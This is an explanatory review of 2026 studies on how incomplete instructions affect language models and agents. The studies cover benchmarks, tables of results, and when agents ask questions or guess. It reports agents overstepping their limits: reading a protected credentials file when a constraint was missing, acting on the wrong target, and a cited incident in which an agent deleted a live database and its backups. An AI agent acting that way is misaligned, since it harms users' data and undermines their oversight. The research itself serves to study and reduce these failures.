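A survey captures what people expect of a model in general, but people also have expectations about each answer, which they often mention only when the answer disappoints them. In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used people's follow-up messages to build a benchmark called ExpectBench. They selected 12,000 conversations from 4.8 million real ones between people and ChatGPT. They then used a language model to list what each user had wanted from the first answer, based on the user's follow-up messages, which produced 34,876 expectations, or about 2.9 per conversation.

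Li and colleagues then gave the opening requests to six models and used GPT-4o to rate how well each answer met the expectations, on a scale of 1 to 5. The highest average score was 2.72. Answers scored relatively well on clear structure and consistent style, and worst on practical usefulness, following the user's specific requirements and adapting to different problems.

The low scores are partly a result of the method, which drew expectations from what a first answer lacked and so omitted users who were satisfied and left. The study also excluded coding, mathematics and conversations of fewer than three turns. It tested GPT-4o and five much smaller models, all far weaker than the best models of 2026. GPT-4o was both the judge and the highest scorer, although its ratings agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 283 expectations.

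In one conversation in the dataset, the user seems to have discovered some of what they wanted only by reading drafts. They supplied a CV and a job advertisement and asked for a cover letter. In later messages, they asked for it to be cut to three paragraphs, found it "a bit grandiose", asked for more fun, found the next version too excited, and suggested a joke. They also wanted it to mention their recent return to America from China. A good writer might have guessed that the letter should be short and draw on the CV, but probably not that the user would want a joke.

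Yao and colleagues' definition of an underspecified prompt separates what a reader could infer from what only the author knows. ExpectBench counts missing either one as a failure of the model. Li and colleagues also asked models to predict users' expectations from the opening request. Even with ten guesses, the best model anticipated about 40% of the expectations. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't understand what users value. The opening requests may also have contained too little information, and comparing the models' guesses with people's would help to decide between these explanations.

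The team also tried using the expectations in training, which makes the study a small test of Hullman and colleagues' thesis. Fine-tuning two models to list users' expectations hardly changed the quality of their answers (one rose from 2.17 to 2.21 and the other stayed at 2.39). A method called LENS raised the scores to 2.37 and 2.50. It leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on that converts a second model's reading of the request into a signal for the main one. Li and colleagues think that written expectations worked poorly as a training target because they vary so much between users. One applicant's wish for a joke, for example, is weak evidence of what the next applicant wants, whereas the rule that survival falls with cancer stage applies to every patient.

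### Missing goals and missing rules

Researchers can test what difference a fuller request makes by starting with a complete instruction and removing something, a comparison that conversation logs don't allow. For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote complete versions of 48 tasks, such as setting the access permissions on a folder, for AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. They then made three kinds of information either ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do.

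The team ran five models from 2026 in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. They tried every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. They checked separately whether the agent had completed the original task and whether it had followed the original constraints, even if its instructions no longer mentioned them.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Both |
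|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, an unclear goal lowered completion by 57 percentage points, while unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73. When the goal was missing altogether, completion fell by 63 points. When the constraints were missing, completion rose by half a point and compliance fell by 94 points.

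A user would notice the missing goal quickly, because the agent delivers nothing or the wrong thing. When a constraint is missing, the user still gets what they asked for. In the folder task, the permissions could be exactly right even though the agent had read a protected credentials file along the way. The violation appears only in the record of the agent's actions, which a satisfied user has little reason to read. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rate the agents slightly higher without the rules than with them.

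A careful assistant might have guessed some of the unstated rules, such as not opening secret material. But none of the 2,880 runs with missing constraints completed the task within the rules, which suggests that many were hard to guess. The team had also deliberately supplied tools that reached protected information. These figures therefore don't estimate how often a forgotten rule leads to a violation in ordinary work.

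Incomplete instructions also changed which models looked best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth of the five models when the team averaged results over the six incomplete versions. The first ranking therefore held only for users who write complete instructions, although Hardt defended benchmarks by arguing that their rankings hold up even when their scores do not.

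### Asking, assuming and guessing

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps if agents can ask the user about missing information. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that leading models could mostly do, and gave the agents a tool for asking questions. A language model that knew the missing information played the user. The table covers two of their three sets of tasks and counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

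| Model | Tool-use tasks: runs with a question | Solved without → with questions | Coding tasks: runs with a question | Solved without → with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Asking questions helped the models a great deal on the tool-use tasks, though they still did worse than with complete instructions. On the coding tasks, most models asked hardly any questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and still solved 79% of them, presumably because it could often find what it needed in the code. But GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on these tasks by asking.

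These agents had an obvious way to ask questions and a user who always replied. In a more realistic set-up, agents mostly guessed. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied the maintenance of software systems, where a wrong guess can destroy data. They cite a 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly working on a company's test system deleted the company's live database and backups. They wrote 69 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a server, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do.

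How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 68% were safe successes when the instruction named the target exactly, compared with 9% when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several things. With such phrases, the agent changed something it shouldn't have in 75% of the runs in which it acted. Overall, agents acted on the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness.

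Agents should be more careful when a mistake would be worse. If two servers fit the description and the agent picks one at random, it will be wrong half the time. That may be acceptable when the agent is only restarting a server, but not when it is erasing one. Yet the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was contained and in 64.0% when it could spread to shared or live systems.

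They asked in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs. Much of this difference came from the models, but the harness mattered too. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that the maker's harness offers an explicit way to ask, which would also help to explain the high rates in Pu and colleagues' experiment.

Whether agents ask also depends on what kind of information is missing. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more as the target became less certain, but not consistently more as the intended action became vaguer. Their explanation is that an agent that can see three possible files has a concrete question to ask. A missing rule is even harder to ask about, because the agent can finish the task without it. Huang and colleagues did not answer their agents' questions, but they estimated that full answers would have raised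 success by 24 points where the goal was missing and by 3 where the constraints were missing. The estimated gain was smaller for constraints mainly because agents rarely asked about them.

Huang and colleagues found that missing information did more harm than ambiguous information, whereas Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than a deletion, because the agent confidently picks a file when it might otherwise have noticed the gap. Both can be right, depending on whether somebody answers the agent's questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that agents with a missing goal would have overtaken those with an ambiguous one (36.6% against 31.6%) if they had received answers.

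Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in "deep research" agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. They first collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers to learn what people leave out. In 176 cases, a researcher's final question contained information missing from the first version. The missing information included the scope, such as the period or population, in 45% of these cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

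The team then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. Reports from three agents usually met the original need significantly less well when the scope or the technical terms were missing, while missing preferences made less difference. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and seldom asked. Quality still fell when they stated an assumption, and under three of the four conditions it fell more than when the gap went unnoticed. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious, so the larger loss doesn't show that stating an assumption makes a report worse.

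The accuracy of the citations did not change significantly. If someone wants to know which countries adopted home delivery of HIV drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic but forgets to mention the pandemic, an agent can write a careful, properly sourced report about the wrong years. Checking the sources would not reveal the problem because, as with a missing constraint, the usual check doesn't cover what the user left out.

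### When vaguer instructions do little harm

Leaving information out of a prompt does not always do much harm. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) gave ten models programming problems with one constraint removed from each. On HumanEval, which describes each problem in a sentence or two, the share solved fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, whose longer descriptions include worked examples and input formats, it fell by only 0.9 points. Long descriptions often repeat information, so a model can find in one part what another leaves out. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models often met requirements that their instructions omitted.

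The average score on LiveCodeBench changed little because gains offset most of the losses. Without the constraint, a typical model failed about 39 problems that it had previously solved and solved about 29 that it had previously failed. In one newly solved problem, a traveller had to visit every city in a road network by the shortest route. The best route covers every road twice, except those on the longest path through the network, which it covers once. In the sample, the roads had a total length of 9 and the longest path was 7, so the answer was 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. A model given the full description subtracted the longest single road, 4, instead and answered 14. When the researchers deleted a line stating that no road was longer than a billion, the model found the right method. Akli and colleagues think that the line, together with a warning about large numbers, had prompted the model to use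 a memorised but unsuitable solution.

They believe such effects are systematic, because on 47 problems at least two models did better and none did worse. They had removed a constraint from 14 of these problems and replaced precise words with vaguer ones in the other 33. But chance could produce a similar pattern, because almost any change to a prompt will make a model solve some problems and fail others. Including problems on which other models did worse, at least two models did better on 27 problems after a constraint was removed and on 69 after the wording was made vaguer. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, the expected numbers would be about 32 and 59.

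The study is better evidence that detail can be redundant than that vagueness helps. Even on LiveCodeBench, removing a constraint had a slightly negative effect on average, and GPT-5-mini, the best of the ten models on that benchmark, lost the most (4 points). Programming problems also don't have hidden rules of the kind that Huang and colleagues removed, such as which files an agent may open, and a worked example would not have supplied those rules.

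### What a question costs

When an agent asks a question, it interrupts the user and holds up the work until the reply comes. Pu and colleagues tested whether agents take this into account by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. In each case, the model made 300 attempts at the tool-use tasks. The gain is the increase in the average share of a task's checkpoints that the model passed. That share was 39.3% without questions.

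| What the agent was told about the user | Questions asked | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy and not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting beside it to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting one, and kept about two-thirds of the benefit. The returns diminished quickly. When the agent knew nothing about its user, it asked 62 more questions than it asked the busy user and gained 6.6 points. It asked the waiting user another 80 questions, which added only 2.3 points. The agent also asked more often when it needed the missing information, so it could partly tell which questions were worth asking.

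Asking more questions didn't always mean asking good ones. A language model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. Pu and colleagues did not measure the burden of interruptions, and they used a program to simulate the user, so impatience was not a factor. Real users do seem to tire of being asked. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests, and that the company introduced a more automatic mode in response to "approval fatigue". Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has approved the last 20 may not read the next one carefully.

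Users can avoid some questions by writing more at the start. Huang and colleagues recommend stating what the agent may do and which data it may use, because agents rarely ask about either. Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact target. Writing more helps only with expectations that the user remembers to state. For the most dangerous actions, such as mass deletion, Ji and colleagues also propose that the operating system block the command or require confirmation, whatever the agent has concluded. Someone then has to state the rule only once, without relying on each user to mention it or each model to guess it.
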